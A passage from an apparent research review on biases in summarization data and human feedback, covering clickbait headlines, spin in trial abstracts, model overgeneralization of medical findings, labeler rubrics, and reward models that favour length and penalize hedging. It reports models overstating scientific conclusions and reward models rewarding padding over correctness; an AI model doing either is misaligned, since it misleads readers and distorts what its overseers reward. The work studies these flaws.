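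In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%, both in relative terms. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%.

Negative words have only a weak effect in any single test. On average, about 3,800 people saw each headline, which means 53 clicks at the average click rate. An extra negative word adds about one click, while chance typically moves the total by about seven. By this rough calculation, the more negative of two otherwise equal headlines would win only about 55% of the time. An editor might never notice the pattern, but over thousands of tests it would still affect which headlines get chosen, and writers who study the winners may exaggerate it.

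Words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with fear reduced them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted that all three would attract readers. Moral language reduced clicks. Positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines that Upworthy tested, so the study shows which way selection pushed the headlines, not that most of them were gloomy.

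Negative words are also only a small part of what makes people click. Robertson and colleagues print an experiment that tested four headlines about a girl's answers to questions about some cartoons. All four contained a negative word, yet the best had a click rate of 1.10% and the worst 0.66%. In the best, the writer says they knew which one "she" would pick, "But It Still Crushed Me", without mentioning the cartoons or identifying the girl. The worst is a better summary, though still not a good one, because it says that her comments about cartoons revealed something troubling about the world.

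A second analysis of the same archive is consistent with this example, which proves little by itself. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of headlines for the same article with the same picture. According to Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, they found across 24,333 pairs that longer headlines did better, as did those with negative emotion words, with "a" or "an", or with pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they". Headlines with "we" did worse. One plausible explanation is that "she" makes readers curious about who she is, whereas a name would tell them without a click. This is a guess, because the study did not measure curiosity.

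Matias reports that 22% of the archive's tests, from June 2013 to January 2014, may not have assigned headlines to visitors at random, probably because of a problem with stored copies of web pages. Both research teams repeated their analyses without those tests and got nearly identical results. A larger limitation is that Upworthy specialized in viral stories, so its results may not carry over to a newswire like the one behind Gigaword, whose headlines have to interest other editors.

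But clickbait has spread well beyond Upworthy. In *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) collected Croatian headlines from mainstream and fringe outlets over 20 years and found clickbait in nearly half of those they analyzed. They attribute it to advertising, which pays outlets for attention. Sharing may add to the pressure. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that journalists have an incentive to write negative stories if readers share them more often.

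These studies all examine human headlines, and none trained a summarizer on headlines chosen for clicks and then measured how it wrote. Some engineers expect a model to exaggerate when they ask it to be appealing. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses one helper model to steer a language model toward engaging headlines and a second to steer it away from clickbait. The worry is reasonable, but the design does not measure whether models exaggerate. A trainer who shares the worry could remove clickbait from the data before training. Anđelić and colleagues found that a smaller model fine-tuned to detect clickbait did so better than general language models.

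### Bullet points and opening sentences

The bullet points in CNN/DailyMail have a different problem, because the dataset leaves out the title that readers had already seen. Syed and colleagues give an example from a story about NASA's plans for the space shuttle. The first bullet begins "This will be first of five launches this year", without naming what will be launched. The title on the website presumably named it.

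Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 judgments to understand why labelers preferred the first three sentences of articles to the bullets. In 20 of them, the opening sentences won by at least three points on the seven-point scale. In 13 of these 20, the bullets omitted a key point of the article, and in ten, they also contained information that the article lacked. The researchers selected the worst cases, so these figures don't show how often bullets fail in general. Still, excluding those 20 would have improved the bullets' relative score by about half a point.

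The journalists were right not to repeat the title in the first bullet, since that would have wasted their readers' time. The habit became a bias when researchers separated the bullets from the title and used them as complete summaries. A model that imitates these bullets faithfully will tend to leave out the main point, even for readers who haven't seen the title. Restoring the titles to the dataset would be cheaper than hiring labelers to correct the model afterwards.

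XSum's opening sentences are less dependent on the title, but they all come from the BBC, which has its own way of starting a story. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) offers evidence that models learn this style. The study compared a summarizer's next-word predictions with those of two other models: a summarizer that could not see the article and a language model that had not been trained on summaries. If the summarizer predicts the same word without the article, and the plain language model doesn't, the word probably comes from habits in the training summaries. Two-word phrases of this kind were much more common in XSum's training summaries than in CNN/DailyMail's. In these cases, part of the apparent summary was a typical BBC opening.

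### Framing in trained models

Pastorino and Moosavi measured framing, the choice of wording and emphasis that promotes one interpretation of an event, in 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. Models fine-tuned on XSum, a dataset of BBC news summaries, had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without that training, so the training seems to have reduced framing rather than taught the models to copy the news writers' framing. Large general models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed events more than the BBC's writers did, and in political news nearly all the most capable models exceeded the already high human rate.

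The fine-tuned models may have picked up some of the BBC's restrained style. But Pastorino and Moosavi caution that many of the smaller systems wrote poor summaries, and garbled sentences are less likely to promote an interpretation. Their correction for labeling errors also pulls all the rates toward the middle, which makes differences between systems look smaller than in the raw labels. The corrected rate would be 16.3% for a system whose summaries were never labeled "framed" and 77.8% for one whose summaries always were.

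The general models had learned from many kinds of text and, in some cases, from human feedback, so the study doesn't show which of these increased their framing. It is evidence against the simple idea that models' summaries are one-sided because the models were trained on existing news summaries, since imitation seems to have reduced the problem, at least for XSum.

*AdvSumm* (2025), which tests a training method for reducing bias, found that most of the framing that remained in its news summaries came from details the model had made up, such as three wounded people whom the article didn't mention. The study also criticizes a common measure of framing, which adds up the emotional strength of individual words and gave one plainly emotional title a score of zero.

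### Political balance

Political slant is a further difficulty when a model summarizes several articles about the same event. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) grouped news articles by event, with at least one article in each group from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher. They had thirteen open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families summarize each group. They then used a classifier to label the sentences of each summary as left, center or right, and compared the share of sentences with each label.

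The models gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. Medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest in their family. Asking for fairness helped only some models. No instruction or selection method corrected the bias in how positively or negatively the summaries treated the people and organizations in the news.

This is evidence about trained models, but weak evidence about where their slant comes from. Huang and colleagues had no human summaries of the same groups of articles for comparison, so it's possible that a human editor might have favored the partisan articles too, since strong claims are easier to retell. The political labels also describe publishers rather than individual articles, and a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral report of a vote. The classifier may also struggle to recognize centrist sentences.

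### Putting the beginning first

News writers usually put the most important facts at the top so that a reader who stops early still gets the point, and summarizers can take advantage of this. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers would rate an article's opening slightly higher than the bullet points even if both were the same length (5.68 against 5.54). Favoring the beginning is therefore mostly a sound norm for news, but it is a bias in texts that save their point for the end.

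*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured whether summaries favor the beginning of the source, using Amazon reviews and news interviews, where the opening is not especially likely to be important. The summaries were on average a little more similar to the beginning (0.828 to 0.860, depending on the model and dataset) than to the middle (0.822 to 0.842) or the end (0.820 to 0.840). Similarity to the beginning was at least 5% higher than to the middle for 5.4% to 7.6% of the reviews and 4.0% to 6.1% of the interviews. The effect is small, and some of these cases would occur by chance.

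The effect may not come from news training, since the reviews showed at least as much of it as the interviews did. Many other kinds of text also begin with the important information, and a model could have learned the pattern from any of them. To test whether news is the source, researchers would have to train the same model with and without news summaries and compare the results on other kinds of text.

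When a model summarizes several articles, their order may also affect the result. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, and warned that this could distort AI-written overviews of search results. Huang and colleagues tried four orders and found no significant effect on quality or political fairness. Both results could hold if the first article influences the summary's content without changing its overall political balance by much. The studies also used different models and measures, which may explain the disagreement instead.

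### Names and nationalities

The clearest case of a bias that persists when the training summaries change involves people's names. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found, in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, that a summarizer called a French writer named Jung Lee "one of South Korea's best-known writers", although the article described a man born in Paris.

To test this systematically, the researchers collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people and swapped the names. In one biography of a French sprinter, they replaced only the name, changing Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara, so the paragraph still described an athlete from France who had won French championships. The summary described him as born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The researchers counted an error whenever a summary gave the nationality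 associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. They used 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries.

They tested BART and PEGASUS, two older language models that were pre-trained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned on XSum. They also tried two ways of fine-tuning BART that change only a small part of the model.

| Model trained on XSum | American names | European names | Asian names | African names |
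|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% |
| BART, small added modules only | 2.06% | 8.14% | 12.76% | 1.37% |
| BART, last layer only | 0.71% | 3.04% | 11.58% | 1.03% |
| PEGASUS, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.62% | 1.37% | 4.57% | 1.60% |

Asian names led to the most errors in every version. PEGASUS made fewer errors than BART because it copied more from the article, about eight words in a row on average compared with about two for BART. Training only BART's last layer also made it copy more.

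To find the source of the pattern, Ladhak and colleagues then gave the pre-trained models, before any training on summaries, the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and had them fill in the country. BART chose the country associated with the name for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European names, 35% of African names and 14% of American names. Its summarization errors followed the same order. Across individual countries, the correlation between the two measures was about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

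When the researchers fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail or *New York Times* summaries instead of XSum, it made fewer errors, but the link persisted, with a correlation over 0.9 in both cases. XSum is known for summaries that add facts from outside the article, so fine-tuning on it plausibly made BART more likely to add a nationality, and pre-training would have determined which one. If so, training on more careful existing summaries will reduce the number of invented nationalities, but those that remain will still mostly be assigned to people with Asian names.

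The evidence for the second half of that account is correlational, because Ladhak and colleagues did not change the pre-training data. They also overstate somewhat when they describe the distribution of errors as unchanged across training methods. The error rate for Asian names ranges from about 6 to 16 times the rate for American names, depending on the version. The order of the groups by error rate varies much less than the size of the gaps between them.

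They ruled out memorization of the Wikipedia pages as the explanation, because BART showed a similar pattern with names from outside Wikipedia. Error rates were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French. They left open whether the cause is stereotyping in the pre-training text or something more mundane. Korean and Vietnamese names, for example, may indicate a single country more reliably than Swahili names do.

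*AdvSumm* found the same bias in BART and reduced it with adversarial training, which disturbs a model during training so that it learns to resist the disturbance. Error rates for Asian nationalities fell substantially, though they rose slightly for a few pairs of countries, such as Great Britain and Japan. Training aimed at this bias therefore reduced it, whereas a better set of news summaries had left it largely in place.

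## Norms and biases in scientific abstracts

Scientists write abstracts partly to persuade, though not to win clicks. An abstract reports what a study did and found, but it also has to convince editors and reviewers that the study matters enough to publish, and then convince readers that it matters enough to keep reading. Cohan and colleagues' datasets of scientific papers use abstracts, which serve both aims, as the correct summaries.

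The need to persuade can discourage exaggeration. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, points out that authors who claim too much may have their papers rejected or make readers doubt their skill. Reddit users don't face these risks when they write TL;DRs.

### How firmly abstracts state their claims

Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read about 14,000 articles from eight journals. For each article, the model identified the main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the claims were similarly strong in all three sections.

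Paywalls and copyright often keep AI developers from using full papers, so a model may have only a study's abstract and miss the discussion, where the authors were most cautious. But Thelwall tested one model on papers from one publisher, and deliberately did not check its ratings against human ones because he wanted to measure how a model would interpret the text. The model may also have rated discussions lower because it associates them with caution. A firm claim isn't necessarily exaggerated, so researchers can't show that abstracts are biased without a standard to compare them with.

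### Spin in clinical trials

Researchers running a clinical trial normally choose a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked. Sometimes the treated patients do no better on this measure than chance could explain, but the abstract still presents the treatment as a success. Medical researchers call this *spin*. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) defines spin as reporting that, whatever the motive, highlights a treatment's benefit despite a non-significant primary outcome or distracts readers from that outcome.

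They examined 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified, non-significant primary outcome. Two readers used a standard form to check each of the 72 for spin.

| Part of the report | Spin in the abstract | Spin in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 27 (37.5%) | 21 (29.2%) |
| Discussion | – | 31 (43.1%) |
| Conclusions | 42 (58.3%) | 36 (50.0%) |

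*"Spin" in wound care research* reports spin in 49 of 72 abstracts and 44 of the main texts, so the abstracts were only slightly worse. In 17 of the abstracts, the conclusions discussed only the treatment's effectiveness. An abstract can agree with the paper's conclusions and still misrepresent the trial, so checking it against the paper won't necessarily reveal the problem.

Later studies of particular fields found similar or higher rates. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (2019) found spin in the abstract's conclusions for 44 of 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant primary outcomes. One of these trials found no significant difference between real and sham acupuncture for fibromyalgia pain, but its authors concluded that acupuncture's efficacy seemed underestimated. Spin was somewhat less common in trials registered in advance (13 of 27) than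 in unregistered trials (17 of 26), though these groups are small and may differ in other ways.

*Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts. In the results, the most common technique was to emphasize that patients in one group had improved since the start of the trial. Trials have a comparison group because patients may improve without the treatment, so improvement in one group can sound like success even if the treatment did not help.

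These figures don't show that spin is increasing, because the fields and raters differ. They also cover only trials with disappointing primary outcomes, where authors have the most reason to exaggerate, so spin is presumably less common in abstracts as a whole. But a model trained on such abstracts gets many examples of describing a failed treatment favorably and few of stating plainly that it failed.

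### How wording affects readers

*Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (2021) cites studies concluding that spin may lead readers to overestimate treatments. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of conclusions rather than spin. The researchers showed 432 people 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, each randomly worded in one of three ways: as a *generic* (a present-tense claim about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They also tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

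On a five-point scale, participants and models together rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points less broadly applicable than generic ones, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points less. Compared with laypeople, psychologists read generic conclusions 0.32 points more narrowly and biomedical researchers 0.48 points more narrowly. A scientist may therefore intend a generic conclusion as a fairly modest claim, while laypeople may take it as a broad one.

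The study is also relevant to whether models should learn from what people write or from what they say when asked. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research finding that scientists often write generics, even about small and unrepresentative samples. But when participants were asked to choose the best wording for a finding, 6% of those who chose picked the generic and 64% picked "this study suggests". Of the 240 experts, 7 preferred the generic. A model trained to follow the experts' advice would be more cautious than one trained to imitate their papers.

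However, participants and models together rated the hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible than the generics. Peters and colleagues think this may be because people found "might" uninformative, although two thirds of the hedged conclusions used "the study suggests" instead. Asking people to rate particular sentences may therefore discourage caution, even if asking them which wording is best in principle encourages it.

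### Authors, reviewers and citing researchers

Other scientists also summarize papers, and they have less reason than the authors to promote them. *TLDR* (Cachola, Lo and colleagues, 2020) compares summaries written by authors with summaries drawn from peer reviews. Its dataset, SciTLDR, has 5,411 one-sentence summaries of 3,229 computer science papers. Authors wrote some of these when submitting their papers to OpenReview, a public reviewing site. Trained students wrote the others by condensing the openings of peer reviews, where reviewers often summarize the paper before judging it. Two researchers then labeled the content of one summary of each kind for 76 papers.

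| What the summary includes | Authors' summaries | Summaries from reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Field or topic | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| Problem or motivation | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| Kind of contribution, such as a method or dataset | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Details of the work | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| Results | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Value, such as "novel" or "state-of-the-art" | 23.7% | 7.9% |

Authors were three times as likely as the summaries from reviews to mention their work's value, and those summaries gave more detail about what the authors had done. For a paper on setting the initial weights of neural networks, the authors wrote that their method had "competitive performance". The summary from the review mentioned "experimental results on small datasets", a limitation the authors left out.

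The students' instructions may explain part of the difference. Cachola and colleagues told them to leave out reviewers' opinions, which would remove some praise along with the criticism. But they also told the students to leave out excessive detail about methods, and the students' summaries still contained more detail than the authors' did, so the extra detail is more likely to come from the reviewers. A model trained on SciTLDR wouldn't learn the reviewers' habits, though, because every summary in the training set is by an author. The summaries from reviews are used only for tuning and testing.

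Researchers often describe a paper in a sentence when they cite it, so a much-cited paper accumulates many short descriptions by other people. In *Generating Extractive Summaries of Scientific Paradigms*, Qazvinian, Radev and colleagues (2014) argue that an abstract gives the authors' view of what is important, while citing sentences give the field's. They describe Nakov and Hearst's study of papers on molecular interactions, in which the citing sentences covered most of the information in the abstract and 20% more concepts, mainly about experimental procedures. Like the reviewers in SciTLDR, the citing researchers were interested in how the authors had done the work. In a larger study of about 2,500 articles, Elkiss and colleagues found that the sentences citing a paper were more similar to one another than the sentences in its abstract were, so other scientists seem to concentrate on a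 few of the things the authors mention.

Citing sentences can also show which contributions lasted, something authors can't know when they write the abstract. And they offer some protection against overclaiming. *Scientific document summarization via citation contextualization and scientific discourse* (2017) lists, among the shortcomings of abstracts, that authors may claim contributions their papers don't make.

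But people who cite a paper have their own purposes. *ScisummNet* (2019) notes that they often mix their description of the paper with discussion of their own work or other papers. A researcher who needs one number from a trial may cite it for that number and ignore the rest. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes one comparison in which automatic summaries built from abstracts scored highest on ROUGE, followed by those built from citing sentences and then those built from full papers. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary, so this result doesn't show that abstracts are more honest.

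*Not too long do read* avoids some of these problems by using notes from review articles, whose authors sometimes add a sentence to important references explaining what each paper contributed. The study collected 35,626 of these notes, mostly about biology and medicine. Their wording came mainly from the results in the cited papers' abstracts, so outsiders don't always neglect results in favor of methods. However, many of the cited papers were already influential, with a median of 308 citations, and a reviewer reading a new submission can't yet know whether its results will matter. By standard readability formulas, the notes were also slightly easier to read than the abstracts, whereas summaries by five open-weight models were harder.

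### Overgeneralization in model summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models broaden the conclusions of the research they summarize. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion generalized if it used a generic, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one trial's conclusion was that dulaglutide, at two stated doses, was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses, the placebo and the time limit.

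When the models simply had to summarize 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, the number of texts with a generalized conclusion was as follows.

| Source | Texts with a generalized conclusion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 |
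| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 |

Across all 200 abstracts and all models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions produced summaries that differed significantly from the abstracts. This is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalized conclusions, an increase that narrowly missed significance. They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek did slightly better here than the older GPT-4 Turbo. All these models are now out of date.

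Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Minimizing the randomness of the output lowered those odds by 76%.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for the medical newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts did not generalize significantly more than the articles' authors, while the odds that a summary generalized were 4.85 times as high for the models tested as for the experts. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might well have overstated the research more. Still, their work shows that existing summaries, written for the writers' own readers, do not always overstate research.

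The measure counts some fairly harmless changes as broader conclusions. For example, it treats changing "was associated" to "is associated" the same way as dropping the doses. The study also wouldn't detect spin that a model copied from an abstract, because it used the abstract as the standard.

### Abstracts or preference training

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest two possible reasons why models overgeneralize. Models may have learned to do this from scientists and science reporters, who often overgeneralize too. Or human raters may have preferred confident, widely applicable answers during preference training, so that models learned to drop qualifications. The study tested neither explanation.

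Their counts weakly support the first explanation. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the full set of 200 leaves 100 from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals, 88 of which already had generalized conclusions. The four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries of these 100 abstracts, almost no change overall. Nearly all of the broadening by these models was in medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense. The models may have applied a style common in general science to a field with stricter conventions. But the 88 abstracts that were already generalized left little room for an increase outside medicine, and raters who liked broad claims could have produced the same pattern.

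Some evidence also makes the second explanation plausible. In three experiments in *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024), people read research summaries divided into sections that they could open or ignore. Readers who knew the topic well skipped more of the simplest summaries, and they most often skipped the text about limitations. Raters who do the same would hardly notice if a model left the limitations out. This evidence is indirect, since these readers weren't choosing between summaries.

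The 2026 experiment by Peters and colleagues is also inconclusive. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively, which the researchers suggest may help explain why models overuse them. But when choosing the best wording for a finding, ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52% of the time and DeepSeek only 4%, so a model can evidently rate generics highly without preferring to write them.

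Comparing existing models can't separate the two causes, because the models differ in training text, size and preference training all at once. Claude's relatively good results suggest that neither preference training nor exposure to abstracts has to cause severe overgeneralization, since Anthropic uses preference training and all ten models were presumably trained on many abstracts. Scientists may also have used AI to edit recent abstracts, so some of the influence could run from models to abstracts.

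In a better test, researchers would fine-tune some copies of one pre-trained model on ordinary abstracts and others on summaries of the same papers that keep the doses, populations and uncertainties. They would then give half of each group the same preference training. If only the copies trained on abstracts overgeneralized before preference training, the abstracts would be responsible. If both groups overgeneralized more after it, the raters would also be responsible. Every copy would already have been trained on abstracts during pre-training, so the experiment could measure only the effect of further training on them.

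## Norms and biases in solicited comparisons

Raters' preference for confident, widely applicable claims might lead models to overgeneralize, so a trainer needs to know what else raters prefer and where their standards come from. Some of those standards are the raters' own, and the rest come from the researchers who word the question, choose the raters and decide which answers are mistakes.

### The question labelers answered

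Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers which summary was better under a rubric of six headings, with more weight on the earlier ones, rather than which summary they liked. Another designer could have worded every heading differently.

| Heading, in order | What the labeler considered | What another designer might have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | Does the summary represent the post well? | Does it contain what a particular reader needs? |
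| Clarity | Is it easy to read, with clearly expressed ideas? | Would a specialist find it exact? |
| Accuracy | Does it have the same information as the post? | Does the post support every statement in it? |
| Purpose | Does it serve the same purpose as the post? | Does it describe the post to an outsider? |
| Concision | Is it short and to the point? | Is it complete? |
| Style | Does it match the post's style? | Is it in neutral, third-person prose? |

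Under the headings for purpose and style, a good summary keeps the aim and voice of the person who wrote the post. If the post casually asks for advice, the summary should too. A labeler working for a manager who needs a neutral account of a dispute would reject many of the summaries that OpenAI's labelers chose.

The wording under the accuracy heading is loose, because a labeler could read "the same information" as a call for completeness as much as for truth. When labelers rated accuracy separately on a seven-point scale, the researchers set a stricter rule that a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score no higher than 5. But they trained the reward model only on the comparisons, where accuracy was one of six considerations.

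The procedure also favored summaries that readers could understand without other context. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which revealed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. The journalists who wrote CNN's bullet points, however, could rely on readers having seen the title.

For news articles, the researchers changed the instructions to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points, and less weight to matching the article's intent. Both changes are sensible, but they mean that the bullet points' average rating of 5.54 depended partly on a decision to be lenient about their form.

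### Training labelers to agree

The researchers first made many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers. Then they drafted instructions for everyone else. New labelers practiced on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. After that, 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare labelers. The researchers also held office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements, and dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

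The agreement rates of 77% between labelers and researchers and 73% among researchers cover only pairs of summaries by the smaller imitation model. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

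The researchers often disagreed among themselves, so labelers could hardly have matched them much better. This level of agreement is good evidence that the training worked, but it can't show that the researchers' standard was right, because they kept labelers partly for agreeing with them. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. They may have corrected oversights, or they may have talked each other into a common view.

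Excluding workers who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and excluding labelers' hesitant choices made it worse. The researchers still used agreement to pick the best of several trained reward models. They tested each model only on choices that labelers made confidently enough that the researchers expected to agree with them 80% of the time.

Of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 62% were women, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. About 43% were in their twenties, nobody was 60 or older, and most had a university degree. These figures may not represent the labelers who skipped the survey, and the researchers did not test whether background affected anyone's choices. They warned that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' own labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and that model trainers should hire labelers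 from the groups the model affects. They considered summarization fairly straightforward by comparison, although they agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs.

A trainer could avoid imposing a rubric by letting anyone vote, but the votes still wouldn't be neutral. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website where people put questions to two anonymous chatbots and pick the answer they prefer. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors, who needed no account and received no training. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education make up about 32% of the topics. Termignon and colleagues caution that the rankings depend on who takes part and what they ask. Nobody knows what standards the visitors applied, whereas OpenAI could write down the standard it taught its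 labelers.

### What a single label leaves out

Seven labelers split four to three on the wedding-dress comparison, a kind of disagreement that a single label can hide. The woman was about to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law and feared she would break down in tears and cause offense. She was also struggling to organize her bridesmaids.

The summary with four votes covered the bridesmaids as well as the dresses, but overstated one of the poster's doubts. The summary with three votes mentioned only her fear of becoming a "blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues call it entirely accurate, though even it changed the post's "I worry about" to "I think I'm going to".

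The rubric supports either choice. Essence comes first and favors the broader summary, while accuracy, concision and style favor the narrower one, which uses the woman's own words. The rubric doesn't say how to weigh these headings against each other, so all seven labelers could have followed their instructions perfectly, whichever summary they chose. Asking a hundred more people would give a more precise estimate of how many value breadth over exactness, without settling which matters more.

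Stiennon and colleagues picked this example from ten contested ones to illustrate the conflict, so it isn't typical. But most comparisons in the training data had only one labeler, which would make a dispute like this look like a clear win. If one of these seven people, picked at random, had judged the pair alone, the narrower summary would have had a 3/7 (43%) chance of winning.

The loss also doesn't account for how sure the labeler was. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,000 of the released comparisons and found that labelers rated the winner "definitely" better in 30% of them and only "possibly" better in 26%. GPT-4 chose the same summary as the labeler in 81% of the "definitely" cases and 61% of the "possibly" cases, so the labelers' confidence contained information that was not used to train the reward model.

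Some disagreement between labelers is noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that removing every contested pair would be a mistake. They studied pairs from the same data that several people had judged. In one pair, about a road trip, the main difference was that one summary included a request for the best route, and the vote was 11 to 11. In another, about a woman dating a married man, the clearer summary won 22 to 0.

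Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with high, low, mixed or randomly sampled agreement. Mixed agreement gave the most accurate model and low agreement the least accurate. They then measured how well the models' scores correlated with expert ratings of news summaries, where 1 means identical rankings. The model trained on high agreement followed the experts' ratings of factual consistency best (0.75, against 0.35 for mixed agreement), while the model trained on mixed agreement followed their relevance ratings better (0.74, against 0.51 for high agreement). The training sets were small, but the results suggest that keeping only comparisons with high agreement may change which qualities the model learns to reward.

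Hu and colleagues tried to infer the labelers' actual priorities. They had GPT-4 check each summary for features such as clarity and invented facts, then ranked the features by treating each feature of the chosen summary as having beaten each feature of the rejected one. Serving the post's purpose ranked first, clarity second and matching the post's style third. Having no invented facts ranked seventh, although the rubric placed accuracy third and style last. Having many invented facts ranked last.

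Labelers marked down summaries with blatantly invented facts, but purpose and tone seem to have influenced ordinary choices more than the rubric called for. The method can't establish this firmly, because a feature that accompanies good writing also appears more often in winning summaries, even if labelers don't care about it. GPT-4 also made some errors. It correctly judged whether a fact was invented in 89% of the cases the researchers checked.

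### Length

When both summaries came from the same model, OpenAI's labelers chose the longer one 54 to 57% of the time, and the two reward models did so 53 to 62% of the time. The reward models chose the longer summary no more often than labelers did when both summaries came from the small imitation model, but about three to six percentage points more often when both came from one of the larger models.

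In the test with edited summaries, the larger reward model scored the new version higher about as often as people preferred it (89.2% against 88.6% of the time) when an edit improved a summary by making it longer. The model fell well behind people only on edits that shortened a summary, favoring the new version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. An appendix to the study gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%.

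The researchers also had the reward models score a post's title against the same title printed twice. The repetition adds length but no information, yet the larger model scored the doubled title higher about 42% of the time. The smaller model did so 15% of the time, so larger models don't always make fewer errors of this kind.

A labeler's preference for longer summaries might be reasonable. But a reward model is meant to predict labelers' choices, so if it gives length more weight than they do, it is biased even by their own standard.

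Later work found similar problems in chat models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 research by Singhal and colleagues on the correlation between length and reward and the wordy models that result. Developers responded by curating their data and correcting their reward models, and some overcorrected.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. Padding shouldn't affect how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually scored it above the wrong one when it was padded. Several newer models had the reverse problem and sometimes scored a concise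 wrong answer above a padded correct one.

### Confidence, agreement and format

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models penalize hedging. They put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and reasoning questions. For wrong answers, all five models favored the version without the hedge, although the hedged version should score higher. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in scoring it above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average.

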